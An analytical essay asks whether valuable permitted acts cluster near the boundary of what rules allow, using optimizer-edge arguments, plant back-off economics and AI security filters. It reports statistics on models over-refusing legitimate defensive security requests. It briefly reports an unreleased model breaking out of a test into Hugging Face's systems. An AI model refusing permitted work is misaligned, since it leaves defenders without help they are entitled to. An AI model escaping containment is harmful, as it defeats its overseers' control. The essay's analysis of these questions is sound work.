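# Whether the most valuable actions lie near the edge of what is permitted

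## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI companies limit what their systems may do. A chatbot may explain how a computer virus spreads, for instance, but may not build one for an extortionist. Because no filter sorts such requests perfectly, developers often block some harmless ones too, chiefly those that resemble the forbidden kind. This precaution makes the systems much less useful if the most valuable help is very close to the forbidden help, but only slightly less useful if most of the value comes from work that nobody would question, like repairing a spreadsheet or translating a letter.

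Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its January 2026 text on how Claude should behave that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm. Anthropic stated this as policy and gave no estimate of how much is lost through too much caution, which is the point in dispute.

The permitted region is the set of acts that a given rule, law or moral constraint allows, and the boundary separates these acts from forbidden ones. Each rule has its own permitted region, so a sales letter can be well within what the law allows but at the edge of what the seller's conscience allows. A near-boundary act is a permitted act that a small change in content, context or purpose would make forbidden. The interior is the set of clearly permitted acts, far from the boundary. A safety margin is a strip of permitted acts that a safeguard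 also blocks so that fewer forbidden ones get through. Anthropic uses the term this way for its cybersecurity filters.

### Why a strong optimizer ends up at an edge

The case for margins draws on a theoretical argument that predates today's chatbots. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in March 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that for most goals one could write down for an advanced AI, the highest-scoring option will be a strange extreme that the designers never had in mind. Suppose someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron and scores it by the amount of water in contact with the inside. The person pictures four buckets, but the machine floods the building because 4,000 buckets score higher. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that a search maximizing some features of a solution tends to push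 all the others to extreme values.

Patches are of limited help. If the designers forbid the machine from moving more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build helpers that carry the rest. If they award one point for a cauldron holding at least four buckets of water, and nothing extra for more, the machine still has a reason to keep refilling it, because that raises its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

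The edge in this argument is the edge of the range of options, not the edge of what a rule permits. An extreme option such as flooding a building might break no written rule. Arbital's companion entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* links the two. When designers forbid the option that a system ranks highest, its next choice is often the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. For example, an AI told to produce human happiness, but forbidden to give people heroin, turns to cocaine. If designers forbid every listed drug, it starts research on a new one. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people soon devise a close variant that is just within the letter of the law.

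The obvious remedy is to leave a margin inside the limit of what is permitted. *Conservative concept*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with numbers. A learner given 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples could conclude that every odd number qualifies, or only the primes from 3 to 19. The narrower reading leaves less room for a bizarre instance, though it does leave some. Adding a margin therefore moves the edge inward, but a strong enough search will still look for extremes inside the narrower region.

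Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital entry that a system built to maximize an explicit goal, minus some ad hoc penalties, looks doomed for many reasons, and that sensible developers would not build one. Even if he is wrong, the entry's argument is of limited use for judging how much value is lost by keeping a margin. It explains why someone would want a margin, but the extremes it describes score well on a faulty measure and are worth little or nothing to anybody. Whether the acts in the margin are valuable to real people is a separate, empirical question.

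### How far an act is from the boundary

Testing whether the most valuable actions lie near the edge of what is permitted requires a way to tell which actions are near it. There are at least three ways, and they can give different answers.

An act's nearness to the edge can be measured by how likely a judge is to call it forbidden. An act that 2% of judges would forbid is in the interior, and one that 45% would forbid is close to the line. The judge may be a court, a panel of people or an AI model, and the result depends heavily on which is chosen. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict their own refusals, counts 75 boundary requests for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for the Claude models and only 18 for Llama 405B, which has a heavy bias toward refusal. For every model, at most one request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. When verdicts are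 this consistent, the measure barely distinguishes degrees of nearness.

Many filters produce a numerical score and block whatever passes a threshold, and the gap between score and threshold can serve as a proxy for the judge's probability. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that after a change aimed at harmful prompts, models also began to refuse some harmless ones. As one would expect, these had scores nearer the threshold than the harmless prompts the models still answered. However, different models' scores run on different scales, so the size of the gap can't be compared directly across models.

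Where a rule limits a quantity, such as a temperature, a dose or a sum of money, distance is what remains before the limit. *Margin-Inducing Optimal Guidance and Control for Atmospheric Entry* (2026) defines the margin for a vehicle entering an atmosphere as the limit minus the highest value reached during the flight. With a limit of 100 and a peak of 92, the margin is 8, however low the values were for the rest of the flight. This is the cleanest measure, but it still depends on how the rule is written. *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization* (2021) notes that a safety margin generally changes when someone describes the same unsafe set with a different formula. For positive numbers, a rule that *x* may not exceed 10 is the same as a rule that *x*² may not exceed 100, but at *x* = 9 the first version leaves a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 19.

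The third way is to ask how large a change would make the act forbidden. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but should decline if the user adds that the knife is for killing his sister. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds test prompts the same way, keeping the event or institution fixed and switching the request from factual explanation to advocacy. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) grades the change by rewriting a text that sets off refusals at three levels: a paraphrase, a version that may drop one person, event or action, and a version that may drop any number of them.

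Rewording a request can leave the requested act unchanged. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests whether paraphrases with the same intent flip a model from answering to refusing. When they do, the model is enforcing its rule inconsistently, which is a fault in the safeguard and gives no evidence about where the rule's boundary lies.

For rules with a number in them, a formula connects the remaining amount to the size of the change. *CSPO* (2026) derives the smallest adjustment that brings a system to its limit, on the approximation that the regulated quantity changes at a constant rate:

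smallest change = amount remaining ÷ rate at which the quantity rises.

If a quantity is 2 units below its limit and rises by 10 for each unit of change, a change of 0.2 brings it to the limit. If it rises by only 0.5, it takes a change of 4. Two acts with the same margin can therefore need very different amounts of change to reach the limit.

The knife example shows that a near-boundary act is hard to define. Almost no judge would forbid a question about whittling, but adding one clause about a bad purpose makes it forbidden, and the same is true of questions about ladders, cars and kitchen cleaners. If every conceivable bad purpose counts as a small change, nearly everything is near the boundary and the claim becomes empty. Anthropic suggests an exercise that avoids this problem, which is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them.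 A bad purpose then counts only if a fair number of the actual senders have it. Any test of the claim has to set such a standard before examining where the value lies.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that the best actions lie near the edge may mean any of the following.

- (A) The single best permitted act is near the boundary.
- (B) Near-boundary acts hold more of the value than their number suggests.
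- (C) Giving them up costs much, given what replaces them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests to an AI system, 95 are clear and worth 10 each, and five are near-boundary and worth 40 each. The total value is 950 + 200 = 1,150. Claim A is true because no clear request is worth 40. Claim B is also true because 5% of the requests account for 200 ÷ 1,150, or 17.4%, of the value. If the system refuses the five near-boundary requests and the users get nothing, the loss is 17.4%. But if a substitute delivers three quarters of their value, the loss is 50 out of 1,150, or 4.3%, and claim C may be false.

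None of the three follows from the others. If one of the five near-boundary requests is worth 40 and the other four are worth nothing, A holds but B fails, because the group has 5% of the requests and about 4% of the value. If instead one clear request is worth 100, A fails, but the five still hold 16% of the value. B also depends on how close to the boundary a request must be to count as near. If twenty of the ordinary requests are counted as near-boundary too, the group has 25% of the requests and 35% of the value, a proportionally much smaller excess than 17.4% of the value from 5% of the requests.

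Claim A has a mathematical version. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that learn by trial and reward. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, earns an expected total reward *J*ᵣ and runs up an expected total cost *J*꜀, which may not exceed a cap *d*. Their theorem is that if every policy that would be best without the cap breaks it, then every best permitted policy *π*\* uses the whole budget:

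*J*꜀(*π*\*) = *d*.

The proof mixes a permitted policy with a forbidden one. Suppose the cap on cost is 8, and the supposed best permitted policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 6. A forbidden policy has a reward of 20 and a cost of 16. A mix of 80% the permitted policy and 20% the forbidden one has a reward of 12 and a cost of exactly 8. This mix is permitted and has a higher reward, so the original policy was not the best. The same argument rules out any other candidate whose cost is below the cap.

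This strongly supports A in its own setting, which is narrower than it looks. The cap must be binding, meaning that the agent would go further without it. It must also apply to an average, or blending is impossible. If a rule instead applies to each act separately and the options are few, the best permitted act can be far inside the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and three acts use 3, 7 and 12 units, with values of 5, 4 and 20. The rule excludes the most valuable act, and the better of the other two uses only 3 units. A policy that uses its whole budget may also do so through a handful of high-cost acts among thousands of cautious ones. Fan and colleagues note that a policy in the interior does not always lose reward; using up spare budget raises reward only where reward and cost rise together. The theorem does not cover B or C.

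Claim C is the one that matters to somebody deciding on a margin, and it depends heavily on the substitute. The loss is the near-boundary share of the value multiplied by the fraction that the substitute fails to deliver. The substitute may be another website, a human expert or a weaker AI model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, for example, describes sending blocked requests to a less capable model. If the information is freely available elsewhere, refusing makes little difference to either honest or dishonest users. The loss can also fall unevenly, which an average may not show. If all five near-boundary requests come from one biologist, she loses a quarter of their value even with the substitute, and everybody else loses nothing.

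### Value to whom, and the cost of what

The numbers so far measure private value, which is what an act is worth to the person or firm that does it or asks for it. Overall value also counts the benefits and harms to others. If each of the five near-boundary requests carries an expected harm of 30 to outsiders, perhaps as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 30,000, each is worth 10 overall, the same as a clear request. A and B then both fail. If the expected harm is 50, each is worth minus 10, and refusing them is a gain. Overall value can also be higher than private value. For example, someone who finds and reports a flaw in widely used software protects many people who never asked for anything. Prices and user ratings reflect private value, so they cannot settle a claim about overall value.

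The loss caused by a rule is separate from the loss caused by a margin added to it. Suppose the same users would have liked to make ten forbidden requests, worth 60 each to them. The rule deprives them of 600. A margin that blocks the five near-boundary requests deprives them of a further 200, or 50 with the substitute. Only this second loss comes from the extra caution, so critics who combine the two overstate it. The shadow price, the value gained by relaxing a binding constraint by one small unit, likewise applies first to the rule. A margin is worth having if the harm it prevents, by catching forbidden requests that would otherwise have slipped through, exceeds the loss it causes. It is therefore easier to justify when the substitute reduces that loss from 200 to 50.

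The eight cases below differ in who or what sets the boundary, such as engineers, AI companies, courts, online platforms or a donor's conscience. Each allows some comparison between acts near the boundary and acts far from it. The cases were chosen for variety, not at random, so counting those for and against the claim would prove little.

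## A chemical plant run close to its safety limits

Numerical limits define what is permitted in a chemical plant: the pressure a vessel may hold, the temperature a catalyst can withstand, and the purity a customer has paid for. Process engineers expect the plant to be most profitable when it runs at some of these limits, often several at once. But they know they cannot hold it exactly there, because the quality of the raw materials drifts and instruments react late. A plant aimed at a limit would spend part of its time beyond it, so engineers aim a little short. They call the distance between the target and the limit the back-off, which Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) describe as a safety margin.

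The size of the back-off depends on how steadily the plant runs. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* gives three things that determine the best back-off, which are the plant's dynamics, the disturbances it faces and its control system. Only the control system is easy to change, and much of the research is about changing it. Narraway and Perkins (1993), in *Selection of process control structure based on linear dynamic economics*, set out a systematic way to choose, on economic grounds, which quantities in a plant to measure and which to adjust. Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti (2019), in *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection*, list that work among some twenty versions of the same idea, which is to choose the control system that loses the least money by staying away from the limits.

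The expectation that the optimum lies on a limit holds outside chemistry too. To make an aircraft wing light, an engineer removes material until the wing starts to break, and the best design is the last one before that. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, where they checked nine engineering design problems, including a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a gas compressor. When the best design was unknown, they approximated it by searching millions of trial designs. In all nine problems, the best design was on at least one limit.

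The nine-out-of-nine result is impressive, but it supports only claim A, that the single best permitted act is near the boundary. It also concerns physical limits, which a designer discovers by pushing until something fails. Tian and colleagues say that when people impose the limits, the optimum may be in the interior. Laws and company rules are limits of that kind. The nine problems also come from a collection of constrained test problems, which probably over-represents cases where the constraints matter.

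### Binding limits and shadow prices

Engineers call a limit active if running the plant exactly at that limit is most economical under current conditions. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, counts disturbances and prices among those conditions, so the active limits can change from week to week. In one of his examples, a fan influences both the carbon dioxide level in a cow barn, which should stay below 1,000 parts per million, and the temperature, which should stay between 5 and 20 °C. Skogestad hopes that the fan can run at 50% most of the time, with no limit active. Only overcrowding or extreme weather pushes the barn to one of its limits.

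The mathematics of this is short. Suppose an operator chooses a production rate *x*, which may not exceed a limit *L*, and earns a profit *f*(*x*) that rises ever more slowly and may eventually fall. Let *x*\* be the best permitted rate and λ the shadow price, the profit gained by raising the limit by one small unit. For a smooth profit curve and a positive *x*\*,

*f*′(*x*\*) = λ,  λ ≥ 0,  λ(*L* − *x*\*) = 0.

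The first equation sets the shadow price equal to the extra profit from one more small unit of production at the best permitted rate. The last equation, called complementary slackness, sets the shadow price times the unused room below the limit equal to zero, so either the operator has used all the room or the shadow price is zero. A limit the operator has no wish to reach therefore does not reduce profit. If a plant has several limits, each has its own shadow price.

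The argument is simpler still when profit is linear, meaning that every extra unit brings in the same amount. If profit is **c**·**x**, moving from **x** to **x** + ε**c** adds ε|**c**|², so the operator can raise profit from any interior point by taking a small enough step along **c**. The exception is when **c** is zero, and then all points tie, including those on the boundary. So whenever a best point exists, there is one on the boundary. If the limits are also linear and the region they enclose is bounded, at least one best point is a corner where several limits meet. Bottari and colleagues say a plant's optimum often lies at such a corner. The theorem by Fan and colleagues described earlier relies on the same kind of linearity.

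Diminishing returns change the picture. Take a hypothetical plant with a profit of

*f*(*x*) = 10*x* − 0.05*x*²,

which peaks at 500 when *x* is 100. The operator keeps a margin of 5 below whatever the limit is. If the limit is 120, the margin rules out rates between 115 and 120, which the operator never wanted, and it costs nothing. If the limit is 100, the operator has to stop at 95 and loses 1.25 out of 500. If it is 80, the rate falls from 80 to 75 and the profit from 480 to 468.75, a loss of 11.25, or 2.3%.

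Whenever the limit is at or below 100, the loss from a margin *m* is

loss = λ*m* + 0.05*m*².

At a limit of 80, the shadow price is 2, so the loss is 2 × 5 + 1.25 = 11.25. At 100, the shadow price is zero and only the squared term, 1.25, remains. The operator runs the plant at the limit in both cases, but only the limit of 80 is binding, since without it she would go further. The loss from keeping a margin depends heavily on this difference, which an observer who sees only that the plant runs at its limit would miss.

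Better control lets the operator cut the margin. If she halves it to 2.5, the loss at a limit of 80 falls from 11.25 to 5.31. She recovers slightly more than half of the lost profit under the same limit, without exceeding it more often.

### The price of back-off in a simulated plant

The detailed simulation in *Plantwide Control for Economic Optimum Operation of a Recycle Process* (Jagtap, Kaistha and Skogestad, 2011) gives an estimate of how much money is at stake in something closer to a real plant. The substances are invented, but the chemistry and layout resemble those of alkylation, an industrial process. Raw materials A and B combine in a reactor to form a product, C, and some of the C then reacts with more B to form a by-product, D. A first distillation column returns unused A and B to the reactor, and a second purifies the C to 99%. A costs $20 per kilomole (a standard unit for amounts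 of a chemical), B costs $40 and C sells for $65. The main limits are on the volume of liquid in the reactor, the reactor's temperature, and the rate at which each column can boil its contents.

At a low feed rate of 70 kilomoles of A an hour, only the volume limit is active. The best temperature is 64 °C, below the limit of 100 °C, so complementary slackness implies that a safety margin of a few degrees below that limit would cost nothing. At 100 kilomoles an hour, the first column also reaches its maximum boiling rate, and at 170 the reactor also reaches its maximum temperature.

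To find the necessary back-off for each of four control systems, Jagtap and colleagues simulated what they took to be the worst disturbance, ten hours in which the supply of B contains 5% of a heavy impurity. They moved the targets inward by trial and error until the worst swing just touched the limits. In the best system, the operator sets the first column's steam supply directly, so the column can run at its maximum boiling rate with no margin. In the conventional system, the operator sets the feed of A, far from the column, and the boiling rate swings more widely.

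| Feed of A, kmol per hour | Yearly profit with no back-off | With the best control | With conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $1.942m | $1.941m | $1.942m |
| 100 | $2.876m | $2.875m | $2.874m |
| 170 | $4.237m | $4.229m | $3.966m |
| 182.1 (most profitable) | $4.382m | $4.370m | $4.193m |
| 188.7 (maximum) | $4.354m | $4.307m | $4.156m |

(In the last two rows, the feed rates are those without back-off. Back-off lowers the feed itself by between 2% and 6%.)

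At the two lower feed rates, back-off costs almost nothing under either control system. At a feed rate of 170, it costs $8,000 a year with the best control and $271,000, or 6.4%, with conventional control. Almost all of the difference in cost comes from the boiling rate of the first column, which conventional control holds at 299.5 kilomoles an hour instead of the maximum of 321.1. The temperature margin is 2.4 °C under both systems, and the volume margins differ little.

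The two other control systems make it possible to estimate that limit's shadow price. Compared with the best control, which needs no margin on the boiling rate, the other three need margins of 7.8, 17.8 and 21.6 kilomoles an hour and earn $86,000, $203,000 and $263,000 a year less. Each kilomole an hour of margin therefore costs between $11,000 and about $12,000 a year. The estimate is rough because other settings differ slightly between the systems, but the loss is nearly proportional to the margin, as expected when a limit binds.

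Jagtap and colleagues report that the highest loss from using conventional control instead of the best control is about 7%, at the maximum feed rate, but the profits they list for that case differ by only 3.5%. Their figure of 6% at a feed rate of 170 is more reliable. They also assumed that the plant may never exceed an active limit, even briefly. A plant that could run slightly too hot for a few minutes would need less back-off.

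The most profitable feed rate is below the maximum, because beyond 182.1 kilomoles an hour so much of the extra material becomes by-product that profit falls. The best operating point is therefore at three limits (volume, temperature and the first column's boiling rate) but inside the fourth, the second column's boiling rate, so "near the boundary" describes it well for only some of the limits.

A process that reaches its limit can also lose very little by backing away. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a controller that heats a surface with a moving laser and must not let it exceed 800 kelvin. Because the controller's predictions were sometimes too low, its limit was set to 787 kelvin instead. In one run the temperature peaked at 799.5 kelvin, so nearly the whole margin was needed. Yet the average laser power changed by less than 0.5%, because the temperature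 swings up and down and the margin affects only the peaks.

In a simulation reported in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), a neural network controlled a process whose starting concentrations were uncertain. With the back-offs set to zero, the network violated almost 50% of the constraints. The profit of a plant with no back-off, shown in the first column of figures above, is therefore a benchmark that no operator could earn while respecting the limits.

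### Who set the limit, and why there

The analysis so far counts only the operator's profit. But many limits exist to protect other people, and counting the effects on them changes how much is lost overall by keeping a margin.

Suppose that production in the hypothetical plant also causes harm of *x*²/80 to its neighbours, through smoke for example. Overall value is then

10*x* − 0.05*x*² − *x*²/80 = 10*x* − 0.0625*x*²,

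which is highest at *x* = 80, where it equals 400. A regulator who knows both the profit and the harm would set the limit there. At that point one more unit would bring the operator 2 in profit and cost the neighbours 2 in harm. This is the classic rule of the economist Arthur Pigou: tighten a limit on pollution until the cost of a little more tightening equals its benefit.

The operator's margin of 5 still costs her 11.25, but it also spares the neighbours 9.69 in harm, so overall value falls by only 1.56 out of 400, or 0.4%. If she complained to the regulator that the margin cost 11.25, she would be right about her own loss but overstate the overall loss sevenfold. These figures leave out the accidental overshoots that the margin is meant to prevent.

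The overall loss is small for short margins because the regulator has set the limit where value peaks, and value changes little near a smooth peak. The loss grows with the square of the margin. A margin of 10 loses 6.25, a margin of 20 loses 25, and a margin of 40 loses 100, which is a quarter of all the value.

A limit in the wrong place gives quite different results, even with the same plant and the same margin of 5.

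| Limit | Operator's loss from the margin | Change in overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (too lenient) | 1.25 | +10.94 |
| 80 (well placed) | 11.25 | −1.56 |
| 60 (too strict) | 21.25 | −14.06 |

The margin raises overall value if the limit is too lenient, because it partly corrects the regulator's error, and lowers it if the limit is already too strict. For a small margin, the change in overall value is roughly the size of the margin multiplied by the difference between the harm from one more unit and the shadow price.

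Economists have measured both sides of that gap for air pollution in the United States. In areas that fail to meet federal air-quality standards, a large new or expanding plant must pay an existing polluter nearby to cut its emissions permanently. The price of these "offsets", in effect the shadow price of the limit, indicates what it costs industry to avoid one more ton of pollution, because a firm that could clean up for less would do so instead of buying them. In *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, Shapiro and Walker (2025) compared offset prices in 16 states and Washington, DC, between 2010 and 2019 with estimates of the harm that a ton of pollution does, mostly through early deaths.

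Avoiding a ton of nitrogen oxides was worth $42,000 to $50,000 to the public, while the average offset, converted to a yearly price, cost $1,100 to $4,300. The limits were far too lenient by Pigou's rule. A firm that stayed a little below its permitted emissions would have given up a few thousand dollars per ton and spared others more than $40,000 in harm. These estimates value each life saved at $8.8 million, but that value would have to fall to about $0.5 million before the limits on nitrogen oxides looked right.

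Houston is the exception. The benefit there of avoiding a ton of volatile organic compounds, vapours that help to form smog, was only about half the offset price, so an additional margin would have lowered overall value. Offsets for these compounds cost less than $1,000 a ton until 2010. Then cheap natural gas drew refineries and petrochemical plants to the area, and the price rose above $10,000. A change in the market can thus leave an unchanged limit in the wrong place.

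Harm doesn't always grow smoothly, so even a regulator with perfect information can't always set the limit where small changes in the rate barely affect overall value. If the plant did no harm up to a rate of 80 and exploded just above it, the best limit would still be 80, but each unit below it would be worth 2 to the operator and harm nobody. A margin of 5 would then lower overall value by the full 11.25, not counting the explosions it prevents. Real processes have milder versions of this problem. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a factory that makes antibodies for medical use. The best share of antibodies with a certain sugar structure is 35%, which is also the lowest share allowed, and the factory has to throw away anything below it. A controller that aimed at exactly 35% often fell short, at considerable expense.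 A wider margin avoided rejected product but kept the process far from its optimum, which also cost money. The right margin balances these two losses and shrinks as control improves.

Other limits are set without weighing gains against harms at the edge. The law against entering a neighbour's garden protects a right rather than balancing the trespasser's gain against the neighbour's annoyance. Some limits are round numbers that an inspector can check easily, and others result from a political bargain. There is no reason to expect overall value to be flat near any of these limits, and keeping a margin might lose a lot of value or might do good. Anyone who applies the flatness argument to a particular rule has to show that whoever made the rule weighed the gains against the harms reasonably well.

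### Many dimensions

A plant has only a few settings that matter, but a piece of advice or a business plan can vary in dozens of ways. With that many dimensions, nearly all permitted options lie close to the boundary, so a safety margin can seem far too restrictive.

Picture the permitted region as a ball in *n* dimensions, and suppose that a margin removes the outer 5% of its radius. The remaining ball has 0.95ⁿ of the original volume, so the share that the margin removes is

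1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The margin rules out 5% of permitted designs in one dimension, 40% in 10 dimensions and 92% in 50. An engineer who hears the last figure may well expect the best remaining design to be much worse than the best permitted one.

If the objective is linear, so that value rises steadily in some direction from zero at the centre, the best point in the ball is on its surface, and its value is proportional to the radius. Cutting the radius by 5% cuts the best value by 5%, whether the ball has two dimensions or fifty. This is because each valuable point in the shell has a substitute in the smaller ball, on the same line from the centre, with at least 95% of its value. The same two formulas hold for a cube, or for any other shape that shrinks by 5% towards a centre inside it.

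The margin's share of the total depends partly on starting "from zero at the centre". If the central design is worth 900 and the best one 1,000, the margin costs 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. But a business with heavy fixed costs might lose 80 at the centre and earn 20 at the best point on the edge, so the same margin of 5 would take a quarter of its profit. Firms with thin profits therefore have good reason to care about small safety margins, even when customers would hardly notice the difference.

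The result also depends on value rising no faster than in proportion to distance from the centre. If value rose with the tenth power of that distance, the same margin would remove 40% of the maximum value. A margin could therefore remove a far larger share of the value in fields where a few options are worth many times more than the rest, as some people believe is true of charities.

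## Help with computer security

In computer security, a few acts can be worth far more than the rest, since repairing one flaw in a web browser protects everyone who uses it. But no measurement shows how close an act is to the limit of what is permitted. Whether an act is legal depends mostly on who owns the computer and whether the owner agreed. A consultant can legally break into a bank's network under a signed contract, using the same commands that would be criminal for a stranger without one.

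Defenders have to do what attackers do at almost every stage. Somebody must find a flaw in a program before anybody can repair it, and attackers search the same code for the same flaw. To learn whether the flaw is serious, an engineer may write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended. A working exploit proves that the repair is urgent, but attackers can also use it to break in. After a break-in, an analyst takes apart the malware (hostile software) that the intruder left behind to find out what it did and how to detect it next time, and in the process learns a good deal about how to write it.

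An AI system usually receives the request without the contract. A court that had read the contract would clear the consultant at once, but a filter that reads only her request might put the chance of a crime at one in three. Suppose nearness to the boundary means how likely a judge is to forbid the work. Much security work is then near the boundary for a machine that doesn't know the facts, even though anyone who does would place it well within what is permitted.

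### Four categories and a wide margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is open to the public and has much stricter filters on security and biology, while Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of vetted organizations. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and intervene when it looks dangerous. When a filter blocks a security request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

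Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Writing an exploit, or testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding a flaw that other AI models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
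| Benign | Repairing a known flaw, or taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets the classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, and that it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request to Fable 5 has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic designed the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models to block only the prohibited and high-risk categories.

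Fable 5 can block both a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) and a programmer with a harmless question about a crash. The tester's work is legal, but Fable 5's own rule doesn't permit it. The programmer is blocked by the margin around that rule because the question happens to resemble an attack. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, restores much of the help lost to the margin but little of the help lost to the rule. It can answer the programmer, at somewhat lower quality, but is of little use to the tester because its filters also cover exploits.

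Anthropic acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. The prohibited category includes hiding from antivirus software and secretly moving data out of a network, which some defenders do regularly to test their own alarms. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

The line between high-risk and low-risk requests also moves. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and as low-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore go from forbidden to permitted once competitors' models can find the flaw too. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before anyone else did would have given attackers something new, but today every scanner detects it.

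### What happened to 2,390 requests from defenders

Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models refuse to help defenders. Its paper *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The overall rate for the three models, all from 2024, was 12.2%.

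The refusal rate varied widely with the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off unnecessary ways into a computer), 34.3% of those about malware, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about analysing logs, the records a computer keeps of its own activity.

The models were more likely to refuse requests that contained attack-like vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for eleven words, among them "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the others. These rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of the words, so roughly seven out of eight refusals were of requests with none of them. A statistical model given only whether a request contained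 an attack word or a claim of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance. One given a numerical representation of the whole text did far better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, not to a list of words.

The models refused students more often when they said they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of those without one. The phrase itself accounts for part of the difference, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed such phrases from the same requests. The models may have learned that attackers often make this claim falsely. The refusal rate was 50% when a request contained both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but this figure deserves little weight because, judging by the other percentages, it comes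 from only about ten requests.

All these rates depend on a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "potentially malicious". A helpful answer that called a suspicious file potentially malicious would have counted as a refusal, which probably inflated the rate for malware in particular. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program had found refusals in 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds.

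That doesn't quite follow, because the 200 checked answers almost certainly aren't a representative sample. The program flagged 50% of them but only 12.2% of all answers. Since the program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the checked answers, the program must have wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 it counted as refusals and missed five refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates held for the full set, the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%, because the misses would offset the false alarms. But the difference between tasks would shrink, with the rate for hardening falling from 43.8% to about 31% and the rate for log analysis rising from zero to about 5%.

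The high refusal rate for hardening requests is stronger evidence of bad filtering than of valuable requests lying near the edge of what is permitted. Closing unused entry points helps almost nobody attack anything, and Anthropic lists defensive configuration among its benign uses. Such a request would have to change a lot to become forbidden. Better models could stop refusing it without helping attackers, and no one would have to decide how much risk to accept.

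The study also gives little evidence of how much value the defenders lost. Campbell and colleagues call hardening and malware analysis the most critical tasks, but they didn't measure how much an answer was worth, and a student who got a refusal could rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Their methods section describes a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have helped, but the results don't include it. They point out that an AI agent working alone is in a worse position than a student, because it may be unable to rephrase and may leave the system exposed.

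### Complaints from the security trade

People who work in security have complained about newer models as well. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) describes the hours an analyst loses when a model declines to decode malware or explain an exploit. His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Hugging Face got its analysis, but the refusal delayed it.

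The Hugging Face case shows that having to switch to a substitute can do a lot of harm even when the substitute is good. If GLM-5.2 did the work just as well, the only loss was the delay, but an hour's delay during a break-in can matter more than a week's delay in an ordinary month. Bianco adds that Hugging Face runs open-weight models as its business and that most organizations couldn't have switched so quickly. He also argues that open-weight models have nearly caught up with restricted ones, so defenders who use restricted models now put up with refusals without getting much better answers.

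Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She says that writing exploits takes the same skill as repairing flaws, hunting for intruders and reviewing code, so restricting AI help with exploits also restricts help with the other tasks. She thinks the restrictions hurt small firms and public bodies most, because large companies can hire people to do what the AI won't. She compares them to the export controls on cryptography in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

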